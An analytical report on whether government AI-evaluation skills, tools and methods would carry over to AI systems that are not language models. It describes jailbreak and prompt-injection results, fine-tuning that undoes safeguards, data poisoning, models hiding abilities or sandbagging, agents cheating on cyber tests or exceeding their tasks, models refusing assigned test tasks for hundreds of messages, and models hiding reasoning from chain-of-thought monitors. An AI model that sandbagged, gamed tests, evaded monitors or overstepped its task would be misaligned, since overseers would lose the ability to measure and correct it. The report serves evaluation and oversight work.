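The practice of adapting attacks to each defence has lasted unchanged. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

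This is good evidence that the principles of attacking AI systems carry over, even when almost everything about the target changes. It is weaker evidence about government red-teamers, because Carlini and Kolter already knew a great deal about how neural networks learn, and a tester whose talent was for persuasive wording would have had much less to carry over. Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued in 2025 that the new problem was harder in some ways even for experts, because a successful attack on a language model is more difficult to define, which makes progress against such attacks more difficult to measure.

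### Would the craft survive the next change?

Any AI system may be capable of more than its first test suggests, so elicitation in the broad sense will always be necessary. Some of the staff's habits would be useful almost anywhere, such as suspecting low scores, trying several computing budgets, and keeping the tasks they use for tuning separate from those in the final test. But today's staff won't necessarily be good at eliciting abilities from every system. Even for language models, AISI in 2025 called current methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

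A change in models' internal design would be the easiest change for testers to handle, because they already have to recheck their techniques whenever a new model arrives. A few methods depend on the current design. In prefilling, for example, the tester writes the first words of the answer and lets the model continue. This suits a model that writes from left to right, but testers would have to find out how it affects a model that revises a whole block of text at once.

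The greater danger is a model that hides an ability and no longer reasons in words, because testers would lose one way of telling whether it lacks the ability or is withholding it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained language models to hide abilities unless the user gave a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it. Prompting with examples and prefilling worked moderately well, but fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) worked best. Testers can fine-tune a model even if they can't read its reasoning, provided the developer gives them enough access.

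Testers would need a method that doesn't depend on wording for a model without a text channel. AISI has already worked on such a case. In October 2026 it reported on protein models that anyone can download, whose developers had tried to make them safe by leaving dangerous data out of training. AISI found that this was effective, but that fine-tuning could potentially undo it.

Fine-tuning serves the same purpose here as a jailbreak. AISI lists this work under chemistry and biology rather than under its red team. The red-teamers study fine-tuning attacks on language models, so they could probably have helped, but they would have needed colleagues who knew what a protein model should be able to do.

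The best precedent for agents trained by trial and error comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, which plays better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, without playing Go well itself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organisation that now ranks chatbots by how hard they are to jailbreak. Its researchers have looked for weaknesses in both Go programs and chatbots, and automated search was useful for both.

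If systems kept learning after release, skill at prompting and jailbreaking would go out of date even faster, since a jailbreak could stop working, or a new one become possible, without the company releasing anything. Attackers could also teach the system bad behavior, as they already could with spam filters that retrain on incoming mail. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make such a filter useless by teaching it to block legitimate email. A red team would have to consider what people could teach a system later as well as what they could get out of it now. AISI's work on data poisoning is some preparation for this, but skill at wording requests is very little. The team would also have to repeat its attacks continually, which is feasible with software but hardly feasible for an expert who needs seven hours each time.

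## Would the evaluation software and methods work on other kinds of AI?

AISI has spent two years on the programs and computer systems that run its evaluations, and much of that work would still be useful for AI that isn't a language model. The main exception is the code that passes tasks to the model and collects its replies, which works only with chat messages.

### How a test runs in Inspect

AISI runs many of its evaluations in Inspect, its open-source toolkit. The toolkit's documentation, *Inspect*, includes an example of a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text called the flag.

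The tester begins with a dataset, a table with one row per task. One column holds the prompt and another the target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. In the flag exercise, each row also supplies files for Inspect to copy into the sandbox. Prompts can include images, but the instructions are in words.

The next part is the solver, the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. The simplest solver sends the prompt and collects the reply. The flag exercise uses the usual agent loop, in which Inspect runs each command in the sandbox and adds the result to the conversation. One version allows 30 messages and three attempts at the flag. The model has to request each action through a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and gives the command to run. It then reads the result in the conversation, so the loop depends on text in both directions.

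The code that connects Inspect to a model has the strictest requirement. Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, and programmers can add others, but every connection has to accept a list of chat messages, a list of tools and some settings, and return the reply in Inspect's own format, according to AISI's *Model APIs*. A language model with new internals, such as Gemini Diffusion, would fit easily because it still takes messages and returns text, and the rest of Inspect doesn't depend on how the model produced the text.

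Testers can limit each run by the number of messages or tokens, or by time or cost, but only the time and cost limits apply to every kind of AI.

When the run ends, a scorer grades it. In the flag exercise, the agent passes if its submitted answer contains the flag. A language model usually grades longer written answers. These ready-made scorers work on text, but testers can write their own in Python to measure something else, such as the shape of a molecule. Inspect then calculates the average and its standard error from the scores alone.

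Finally, Inspect saves a log of the task, the settings, every input, output and score, any errors and the number of tokens used, according to AISI's *Log Files*. It also counts refusals, which is useful only for systems that can refuse. A companion program, Inspect Scout, searches the logs for signs that something went wrong. Scout's main record of each run is a thread of chat messages, as Meridian Labs' *Transcript API* shows.

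Inspect can resume an interrupted test and keep the results of the tasks already completed, which saves money when the model is frozen. But if a system kept learning after release and changed before the test resumed, the final score would combine results from two different versions, and the tester might not notice.

A programmer could still use Inspect to test a protein-design model such as RFdiffusion. An adapter could take a message containing the coordinates of a target molecule, run the model and return the new protein's coordinates as text. Inspect would then run many designs in parallel, record them and retry any failures. But its tools for prompting, tool calls and refusals would go unused, and the programmer would have to write a scorer for proteins. Ordinary software for managing scientific computing jobs would work about as well.

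AISI used to call Inspect a framework for "large language model evaluations" and now uses the broader term "frontier AI evaluations". However, Inspect still has to communicate with a model through chat messages.

### The rest of the platform

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide for organisations that want to build a testing platform like its own. It divides the platform into five layers. Evaluate is the testing framework, and Isolate covers the sandboxes. Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they use, so that AISI can audit requests and control costs. Run is where researchers work, and includes their machines, data and computing power. Scale lets them use supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download.

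| Layer | New internals | No text channel | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Carries over | Needs new connections, tasks and scorers | Runs, but may mix results from different versions |
| Isolate | Carries over | Mostly carries over | Must also reset the model |
| Connect | Carries over | Needs new data formats | Must record exact versions |
| Run | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
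| Scale | May need new software for running models | Depends on the system's size | Must support training |

Isolation is easy to reuse because it wasn't developed mainly for AI. Software engineers have long used it to run programs they don't trust. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, separates restrictions on which tools a model can use, whether its code can affect the host computer, and what it can reach over a network. The host and network restrictions would work on almost any program. But they would hardly matter for a protein-design model, because its output is a file and the danger begins when somebody makes the molecule.

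AI that keeps learning after release would be harder to test. Inspect keeps the model outside the sandbox and runs only the model's commands inside it. After each run, testers can wipe the sandbox and start with a clean copy, which is enough if the model itself doesn't change. But a model that learned from the run would keep what it had learned, perhaps including the answers. Testers would have to save a copy of the model before each run and restore it afterwards, and for a commercial system perhaps only the developer could do that.

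In 2026 AISI found that agents with internet access had acted against outside people and organisations during cyber tests. The lessons in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) are to control network access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and assume that a capable agent may go beyond its task. These lessons would apply equally to an agent with no text channel, although a monitor that reads the agent's messages would need replacing.

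The Connect layer would need better records if models kept changing. Logging the model's name is enough when the model stays the same for months. If the model changed every day, the developer would have to attach a version number to each reply and keep old versions available for retesting.

The computers used for large-scale testing would be useful for testing any kind of AI, but some of the software is more specialized. Programs such as vLLM, which make large language models run quickly, were written for models that produce one token after another, so a diffusion model may need different software. RFdiffusion is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so testers wouldn't need a supercomputer for it. To study a large system that learned as it worked, they would have to train it as well as run it, and training takes several times as much memory.

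### Reusing a simulated network

AISI tests agents' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. It gives the agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works through many steps alone. Suppose AISI had built a 20-machine range for language-model agents and then needed to test an agent that had learned to attack networks purely by trial and error and could not read or write.

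Simple agents of this sort already exist. In 2021 Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, a program for training them on a simplified network. The agent receives numbers that describe what it has found so far, such as machines and stolen passwords. It chooses from a fixed set of moves, such as attacking a weakness in another machine, and earns a reward for each valuable machine it captures.

AISI could keep the 20 machines, their weaknesses and defences, the goal and the isolation. It could also score the same outcome, but it would need different code because there would be no written answer to search for a flag. The new code could check whether the protected data had reached a machine that the agent controlled. AISI could still compare the agent with human hackers. An earlier version of AISI's *Inspect* describes a feature that lets a person take the model's place on computing tasks.

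Nearly everything between the agent and the network would be new:

- AISI would need a program that turned the state of the network into numbers. If it left out a file that a human attacker would have checked, the agent could look weaker than it was.
- Another program would turn the agent's chosen moves into real commands. If the move "attack machine 7" launched an expert's ready-made attack, the agent would get credit for the expert's skill.
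- The agent couldn't read an instruction to find the customer database. AISI would have to express the goal as a reward and train the agent on it, unless the agent's developer had provided some other way to set goals.
- Limits on tokens would give way to limits on time, moves and practice.
- To see how the agent got in, staff would need a tool for replaying its moves, since there would be no conversation to read.

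How much practice to give an agent would be the hardest of these to settle. A language-model agent can attempt an unfamiliar network straight away, while a trial-and-error agent might need a million attempts on similar networks first. At a minute each, these would take almost two years on one copy of the range, or about 17 hours on a thousand copies. AISI would probably train the agent in a faster, cruder simulation and save the range for the final test. With too little practice, the agent would look safe when it wasn't, but if it practised too much on the same network, the test would show only that it had memorised the route.

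Even the network might need changes. If one step involved finding a password in an employee's email, an agent that couldn't read would get stuck there. It might still be dangerous on a network that didn't require that step.

The engineers who built the range could do most of this work because they would already understand the machines and the attacks. They would need help from someone who has trained such agents, especially to decide how much practice is fair.

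If the new agent were instead a language model that learned after release, AISI could use the whole test unchanged, but only once. The agent might have learned the network's layout during the first run, so staff would need a new layout for each later run or a way to restore the agent's earlier state.

### What the error bars assume

The arithmetic of a test score doesn't depend on how the system works, so it is the same for a language model, a protein designer or one of the face-recognition programs that NIST has tested for years. Suppose any of these systems solves 60 of 100 tasks. If those tasks are a fair sample of a larger set and the results are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the system's success rate on the larger set is probably between 50% and 70%.

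Running each task several times makes the result more precise, but only up to a point, because some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) use a rule from Evan Miller of Anthropic to decide when to stop. They run 100 tasks ten times each, then measure how much the results vary between runs of the same task and how much the average scores vary between tasks. More runs add little precision once the variance between runs, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the variance between tasks.

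In the example above, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose half of it comes from differences between runs of the same task and half from differences between tasks. Ten runs per task would reduce the standard error from 4.9 points to √((0.12 + 0.12/10) / 100), or about 3.6 points. Infinitely many runs would reduce it only to 3.5 points.

Testers can also get more from their data by comparing two systems task by task. Suppose system A solves 60 of 100 tasks and system B solves 70. If the testers treat these as separate results, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 6.7 points and could easily be luck. But if B solved 12 tasks that A failed, and A solved two that B failed, comparing task by task gives a standard error of 3.6 points, which makes the gap very unlikely to be luck.

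AISI has added several tools of its own. HiBayES, from 2025, is a statistical model that accounts for how an evaluation's tasks are grouped. Another tool, optstop, from 2026, keeps running tasks where the result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. Both are versions of methods that statisticians use in other fields, and AISI could apply the same ideas to systems that don't use language. Another AISI project from 2025 measures how reliably language models grade, and it would be of little use where there is no text to grade.

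All these calculations assume that every run tests the same system, which wouldn't be true if the system kept learning after release. Suppose a system solves 25 of the first 50 tasks, learns from them, and solves 35 of the next 50. Its score is 60% and the formula still gives a standard error of 4.9 points, but by the end of the test its success rate is about 70%. Adding tasks wouldn't fix this, because it would give a more precise average of versions that no longer existed. The results also wouldn't be independent, because each task would help the system with later ones.

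The best remedy is to freeze a copy of the system and test that. The error bars would then be correct for the copy, and testers could repeat the test every week or month to see how much the live system had changed. Factories have used control charts to track gradual changes in their products this way since the 1920s. But testers would need about 350 tasks in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70%. Ideally the tasks would be new each time, in case the system had learned from the old ones.

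It isn't always obvious what to freeze, because an agent might store what it learns in a database outside the model. In February 2026, AISI reported that the international network of AI institutes agreed on the need to test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled how to do it.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

A precise score is useless if the test measures the wrong thing. The same network, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, published its first guidance on testing in July 2026. The guidance builds on CAISI's draft best practices for automated benchmarks, which NIST (2026) had recently released for public comment.

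NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers only language models, and leaves out agents, red-teaming and studies of uplift. But little of its advice on choosing a test applies only to language models. It recommends that testers define exactly which ability they want to measure, explain why their tasks represent it, and make the test resemble real use. It also recommends checking that the questions haven't leaked into the training data, and comparing automated grades with human ones on a sample. Someone testing an AI model that designs proteins could follow nearly all of this advice. The main exceptions are the parts about prompts and refusals.

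But following the advice takes knowledge of the particular technology. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory made proteins that RFdiffusion had designed to bind to five targets. All of the designs had passed a computer check, but only about 19% bound to their targets in laboratory tests. A tester who relied on the computer check would have badly overrated the model. NAAIMES warns that automation can tempt evaluators to measure whatever is easiest for a machine to score. That temptation would be strong with proteins, because laboratory tests are much slower than computer checks.

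Agents trained by trial and error often find ways to score well without doing what the tester wanted. In 2016 OpenAI described one that earned high scores in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets without finishing the race. Language-model agents do this too. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff therefore have plenty of practice at questioning high scores, though they mostly investigate by reading what the agent wrote, including any chain of thought.

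A bad score can also be misleading. An agent that works out it is being tested may behave differently or deliberately do badly, according to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* An agent with no text channel couldn't recognise AISI's name in a file, but it might still react to differences between a simulated network and a real one.

New internals could cause a less obvious problem. All the existing tests would run without errors and give believable scores, but the relationship between those scores and real danger might change. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, advises testers with limited resources to begin with quick tests and do more only if the results warrant it. That works if models that do badly on a question set usually also do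 badly in the laboratory or on a network. A differently trained model might be poor at answering questions but very good at practical work, so testers would stop after the quick test and miss the danger. To guard against this, they could run the practical tests on the first few models of any new design, however badly those models did on the quick ones.

### Can coding agents rebuild the tools cheaply?

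It would hardly matter that the old testing software was specific to language models if new software took only a week to write, but until recently it took far longer. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, saying that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves".

Individual tests were also slow to build. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers to rewrite published evaluations for Inspect in five-week programmes, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. The new versions had to give results within 5% of the published ones, but at first they often didn't, because the original researchers hadn't published all their settings.

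Coding agents can now do much of this work. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave an agent the materials from four papers and had it reproduce their results, in 12 runs in total. They required the agent to record evidence for each claim in a paper rather than relying on its report that it had finished. The agent matched all 158 targets it had recorded, though repeated runs differed in how they divided a paper's claims and in how closely the numbers agreed.

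That is encouraging for government offices, because a new testing platform would involve similar programming. The connections to models would probably be the easiest part to replace. AISI already has to repair them constantly. In October 2026, for example, it was still releasing fixes for changes in companies' software, including a new version of OpenAI's Python library. Coding agents could also write most of the programs that the cyber range would need for an agent with no text channel.

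Checking the results would take longer. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated and sped up old scientific programs, and much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying it. Those researchers could compare each new program with the old one, and Hans and Bilionis could check against published results. Testers running the first evaluation of a new kind of AI would have nothing similar to compare against. If a bug hid half the network from the agent, the agent would get a low score, and the testers might conclude that it was safe.

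Security work is also still slow. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in the summer of 2026 while it improved their security. The first phase took several teams about two months, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Coding agents were widely available by then, but staff still had to decide which risks to accept and make sure the new controls worked.

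Because coding agents can write new software quickly, it is therefore a fairly small problem that Inspect is specific to language models. Coding agents help less when nobody in the office understands the new system. An agent might take an afternoon to write a program that ranks a thousand protein designs, but somebody would still have to choose which ones to make, and then wait for the laboratory to find out whether they bind.

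## How much of the staff's machine-learning knowledge is general?

A coding agent can write a test for an unfamiliar system, but somebody needs machine-learning knowledge to interpret the results. The most general parts of that knowledge would apply to any neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers called weights. RFdiffusion, KataGo and the systems LeCun wants to build are all neural networks. The most specific parts concern how particular models behave, and they can go out of date within six months even if nothing replaces language models.

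### From general principles to passing habits

The most general knowledge is about optimisation and generalisation. Training a network means changing its weights in many small steps to reduce its errors, and the network generalises if it also does well on examples that weren't in its training data. Testers use this knowledge when they fine-tune a model to bring out a hidden ability, or when they ask whether a high score reflects skill or memorised answers. None of the three changes would make it obsolete.

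General machine-learning knowledge would be more valuable if systems kept learning after release, because staff would have to predict what a system might learn from its users and what it might forget. Networks that learn new tasks often get worse at old ones. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chatbot even on harmless examples could weaken its refusals. A system that learned every day could lose a safeguard in the same way, without anyone attacking it.

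Knowledge of reinforcement learning helps testers understand why agents cheat. The AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team recently reproduced an experiment in which learning to cheat on tasks led a model to misbehave in other ways, and the institute lists building large-scale reinforcement-learning systems among the team's possible projects. This knowledge would be essential for testing an agent trained only by trial and error, but staff who learned it on language models would have gaps. An agent without pretraining on text has to find its first success by chance, and its developers spend much of their effort on simulators and on getting it to explore.

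Testers use scaling, the relationship between computing power and ability, to guess what the next model will be able to do and decide which tests to prepare. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text roughly followed the formula L = A/C^α, where C is the computing power spent on training and A and α are constants. With their α of about 0.05, ten times as much computing power cut the error by about 11%. Similar formulas describe models of images and video, and Andy Jones found in 2021 that programs that learned the board game Hex by playing themselves also improved predictably with more computing power.

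The constants in these curves differ from one kind of system to another, though. If a system had new internals or no text channel, testers would need results from several sizes of it before they could draw a new curve. Even then, the curve might predict the system's error without showing whether the system could break into a bank's computers. If a system kept learning after release, this knowledge would be even less useful, because the computing power spent before release would no longer determine what the system could do.

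Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks in which each token can draw on information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. Knowing how transformers work helps testers work out why an agent loses track of a long task and where in the network to look for signs of deception. The AI Security Institute pays its Model Transparency staff outside the usual government framework partly because the job requires expertise in "advanced AI architectures".

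The staff's machine-learning knowledge could become obsolete if AI systems had a different internal design, although this change would affect most of their other skills less than other changes would. The knowledge might still apply to a system that doesn't read or write text, because several leading protein models are transformers that read amino acids instead of words.

Understanding the architecture well also helps when only part of it changes. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, noted press reports in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra passes its data through the same layers several times before it produces each token, and rumours that it was "hiding" its reasoning. He explained that repeating layers doesn't by itself stop a model from writing its reasoning down. It adds calculations between one token and the next, as extra layers in a bigger model would, so the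 model may need to write less. Somebody who understood transformers could have worked this out before running any tests.

The knowledge that goes out of date fastest is about how companies currently train their models and the habits that result, such as refusing in stock phrases or flattering the user. Testers need it to interpret odd results. Any of the three changes could make it obsolete, and so can an ordinary new release. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what to put in their chain of thought. Models often wrote that they were failing to follow the instructions but still didn't correct themselves. More training after the initial stage seemed to make them worse at it.

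By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra controlled its chain of thought (its written reasoning) better than its predecessor. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, one of the main forms of later training, can increase this control. A tester who learned in spring that models can't control their written reasoning would have been wrong about the newest model by autumn.

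### Reading what agents write

Much of the staff's practical understanding comes from reading transcripts, the full records of what agents did during a test. In October 2025, AISI's Science of Evaluation team described how it does this. It had given nine models 71 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Each contained the instructions, the model's comments, any reasoning it wrote, its commands and the results. Many ran to more than 10,000 words, so nobody could read them all.

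The team began by reading a sample of failed attempts by hand, looking for bugs and for signs that a model wasn't really trying. It then used software to measure things like message count, comment length and how often each model used each tool. Finally, it searched for telltale phrases and had another language model check individual messages for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible. Checking 90 transcripts for one such statement cost about £30.

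One model's results were nearly useless. In about 30% of its attempts, it repeated an apology and refusal for roughly 800 messages. It usually submitted the refusal through the tool meant for answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

Other models gave up more gradually. Three of them often declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do instead. Another addressed the user as "My dearest friend" before explaining at length that it had failed. AISI also found that two models from one company had hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the staff had set it to "high". AISI couldn't tell how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems.

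CAISI has a similar skill. It built a tool that uses a language model to search its transcripts, and NIST reports that the tool found agents that cheated by getting hold of solutions or exploiting the way the tests were graded.

Some of this would work on any agent that acts in steps. For example, counting its moves would show whether it had stopped or was repeating the same moves. But the AISI team understood the 800-message attempts because the model had written an apology. If an agent with no text channel stood still for 800 moves, it might be refusing, stuck or affected by a bug in the test, and the record could look the same in each case. The tool that searched the messages wouldn't help either, because a language model would have nothing to read.

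A model that worked differently inside would still leave a readable record of its commands and answers, though perhaps not of its reasoning. If a model kept learning after release, its transcripts would be readable, but they might describe a version of the system that no longer existed, and they might leave out what the agent had learned from earlier tasks. Today's agents usually keep their memories in text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, warns that future agents may store them as numbers or as changes to their weights.

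The team advises evaluators to look for positive evidence that a test measured what they intended and to check the results in more than one way. This general advice would apply to all of these systems.

### The written record is becoming less informative

The chain of thought is often the most useful part of a transcript for a tester. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several companies and AISI, called systems that think in human language a unique opportunity for safety, because people can check their reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. That opportunity depends on whether the model needs to write its reasoning down and whether what it writes is a reasonably accurate account of what it is doing.

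Both conditions are weakening. On 2 December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a study based on its tests of models before release. Among other things, it measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

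This change has surprised specialists. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, their technical report on the study, that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a broader set of tasks than AISI's maths problems and found that it could probably already manage 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

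Nobody had to invent a new kind of AI for this to happen. In its November study, OpenAI found that models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, which developers were trying to achieve anyway. Some changes in architecture helped as well. A model that did all its reasoning in numbers would take away far more of the record, and the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will take over, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

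Reading transcripts is still worthwhile for now, especially for behaviour that takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. Without the reasoning, testers can rely on an agent's actions, but *Loss of Oversight* describes these as a minimum level of oversight that isn't enough alone. AISI is unlikely to miss a decline in the usefulness of reading transcripts, because the people with this skill are the ones measuring the decline.

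### Looking inside the network

Interpretability offers another source of evidence, the network's internal activity. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that checks such a list for one property. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

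The x's are the activations. Researchers find the w's and b by training the probe on labelled examples, such as cases where a model was honest or deceptive. The probe flags a new case as deceptive if s is high enough.

AISI has tried this on sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. In experiments described in *Why we're working on white box control*, its staff told two freely available language models to sandbag. Probes detected the sandbagging extremely well in the smaller model on simple tasks, where a monitor with access only to the model's outputs did poorly. The probes did worse on the larger model, even on simple tasks. They did worse still on a complicated coding task, partly because they confused deliberate failures with genuine mistakes.

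A later AISI exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), had one team prepare models that hid their abilities and another try to find them. The probes again showed promise, but the second team had trouble interpreting and calibrating them and couldn't be sure they worked. It had more success with fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, which brought back every hidden ability. So interpretability is not yet a dependable skill even for the systems it was mostly developed on.

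A probe can find only what somebody has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody has specified in advance. They address the problem that a network mixes many concepts together in the same activations. *PairSAE* (2026), a paper on protein models, gives a common form:

h = σ(Ex + b_enc)

x̂ = Dh + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations. The table of numbers E, with the constants b_enc, turns x into a usually much longer list, h. The function σ removes negative values and leaves only a few entries of h nonzero. D and b_dec then turn h into x̂, an approximation of x. During training, researchers adjust E, D, b_enc and b_dec until x̂ is close to x even though h has few active entries. Each entry of h, known as a feature, may then correspond to one recognisable concept.

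A probe requires access to a model's activations and some labelled examples, and a sparse autoencoder requires a large sample of activations. Neither method requires text, but researchers who study language models use text to decide what the activations mean. To train a deception probe, they need examples of deception, which for a chatbot are written statements. To understand a feature, they usually read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read them.

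Some newer tools depend more heavily on language. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, describes one that translates activations directly into written descriptions. The Model Transparency advertisement mentions activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Less skill may therefore carry over for staff who specialise in these tools than for those who work with plain probes.

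The transformer matters mainly because researchers use its structure to decide which activations to study. They typically take those for one token at one layer. With Gemini Diffusion, they would also have to choose one of its passes over the text. That would require some experiments and new software, but probably not a new specialism.

Learning after release would be a more persistent problem, because the model's weights would keep changing and a probe trained in March might give wrong readings in April. Testers could reuse their labelled examples to retrain the probe on each new version, provided the developer kept giving them access.

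### Interpretability without words

Researchers have already used these methods on systems that don't handle language. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio were studying image classifiers when they popularised linear probes in 2016. The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders comes partly from 1990s research on how the brain processes images. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja used sparse autoencoders to stop an image generator from producing chosen objects and artistic styles.

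Proteins have attracted the most work. InterPLM trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), InterPLM found thousands of features that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind. This was a fairly easy case, because ESM-2 is a transformer that treats a protein much like a sentence.

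Evo 2, a DNA model, is a stronger test because most of its layers are not transformer attention layers. The review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's features corresponded to parts of genes, including exons, which a cell keeps, and introns, which it cuts out. *PairSAE* studies a model even further from text, one that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. The researchers used the model's list of activations for each pair of positions instead of one list for each amino acid.

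Researchers have also been able to read the plans of trial-and-error agents, at least in simple games. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The agent didn't use text and wasn't a transformer. Simple probes could identify the route it planned for each box, and the researchers could change its plan by altering its activations. Similar methods might eventually recover some of the information testers lose when they can't read an agent's reasoning. But Sokoban has a small grid and four moves, so the researchers knew what a plan would look like. Knowing what to look for would be much harder with an agent that attacked computer networks.

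Lack of subject knowledge is the main limit on applying interpretability skills to other kinds of models. One team had GPT-5 agents label all 16,384 features of a newer protein model, and the labels included 2,984 binding sites. An interpretability researcher from AISI could probably run the same process, but a biologist would have to check the labels, because the researcher wouldn't know whether a supposed binding site was real.

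The staff would also need different goals. A deception probe would be pointless on a protein-design model, because it doesn't make statements. A more useful probe might check whether the model had learned to recognise toxins even though its developers had left them out of the training data.

### Why experience could mislead

Staff could probably use most of their machine-learning knowledge on any new kind of neural network, because the principles of training apply widely and researchers have moved the main interpretability methods between images, language and biology without reinventing them. Much less would carry over to a brain-like algorithm of the sort Byrnes expects if it didn't use neural networks as we know them, but the other leading proposals do.

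The opposing argument is that people who have spent three years with language models have formed intuitions they may not think to question. For instance, they expect a capable system to have broad abilities, because a language model that writes good code can usually also discuss chemistry. But KataGo can only play Go, and another agent trained by trial and error could fail several easy tests and still be dangerous at one difficult task.

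Testers could make a more serious mistake with fine-tuning by stopping it too early. In AISI's exercise, one demonstration was enough to recover a hidden ability, so a tester might reasonably expect any real ability to show up after a little training. That expectation suits language models, which usually acquire the ability during their initial training and need little more to use it. Fine-tuning is also a sound way to test a trial-and-error agent, but one that needed as much practice as the agent on the cyber range would have to be trained for far longer.

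Both arguments are right, but about different kinds of knowledge. Staff who know why a method works are more likely to ask whether the reason still holds for a new system than staff who know only that the method has always worked. The kind of knowledge staff have probably varies a great deal within each office. A researcher who has trained several kinds of neural network should adapt more easily than a security specialist who learned about AI by attacking chatbots, even if the specialist is the better tester today.

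Intuition is most likely to mislead staff when a system's internals are new. Nobody at AISI would assume that a protein model thinks like a chatbot, but it is easy to assume this of a system that chats in fluent English, even if it works differently inside. A sensible precaution would be to try each method on a known case. For example, testers could ask the developer for a copy of the new system with an ability deliberately hidden, and see whether their usual fine-tuning or probes find it. If they don't, failing to find hidden abilities in the real system is very weak evidence that it has none.

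## Do threat modelling and policy judgment depend on the kind of AI?

Searching for a hidden ability is worthwhile only if it could lead to harm, and staff use threat models to decide which abilities could. Threat modelling depends much less on the technology than prompting or reading transcripts does, provided the harm starts with a person who wants to cause it. If the harm comes from the system's own behaviour, staff have to make assumptions about how its developer trained it, and those could be wrong for another kind of AI. Policy judgment also depends partly on the kind of AI. Explaining an uncertain result to a minister would be much the same job for any AI, but getting access to a model before its release depends on a few companies and their habits.

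### How a threat model works

The procedure has roughly five steps:

1. Name the actor and the goal.
2. List the steps between the actor and the harm.
3. Find the step that stops most attempts.
4. Ask what AI changes there.
5. Choose a test that measures the change.

Some arithmetic shows why the third step matters so much. If a criminal makes N attempts, and each has to get through several steps, the expected number of successes is

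successes = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

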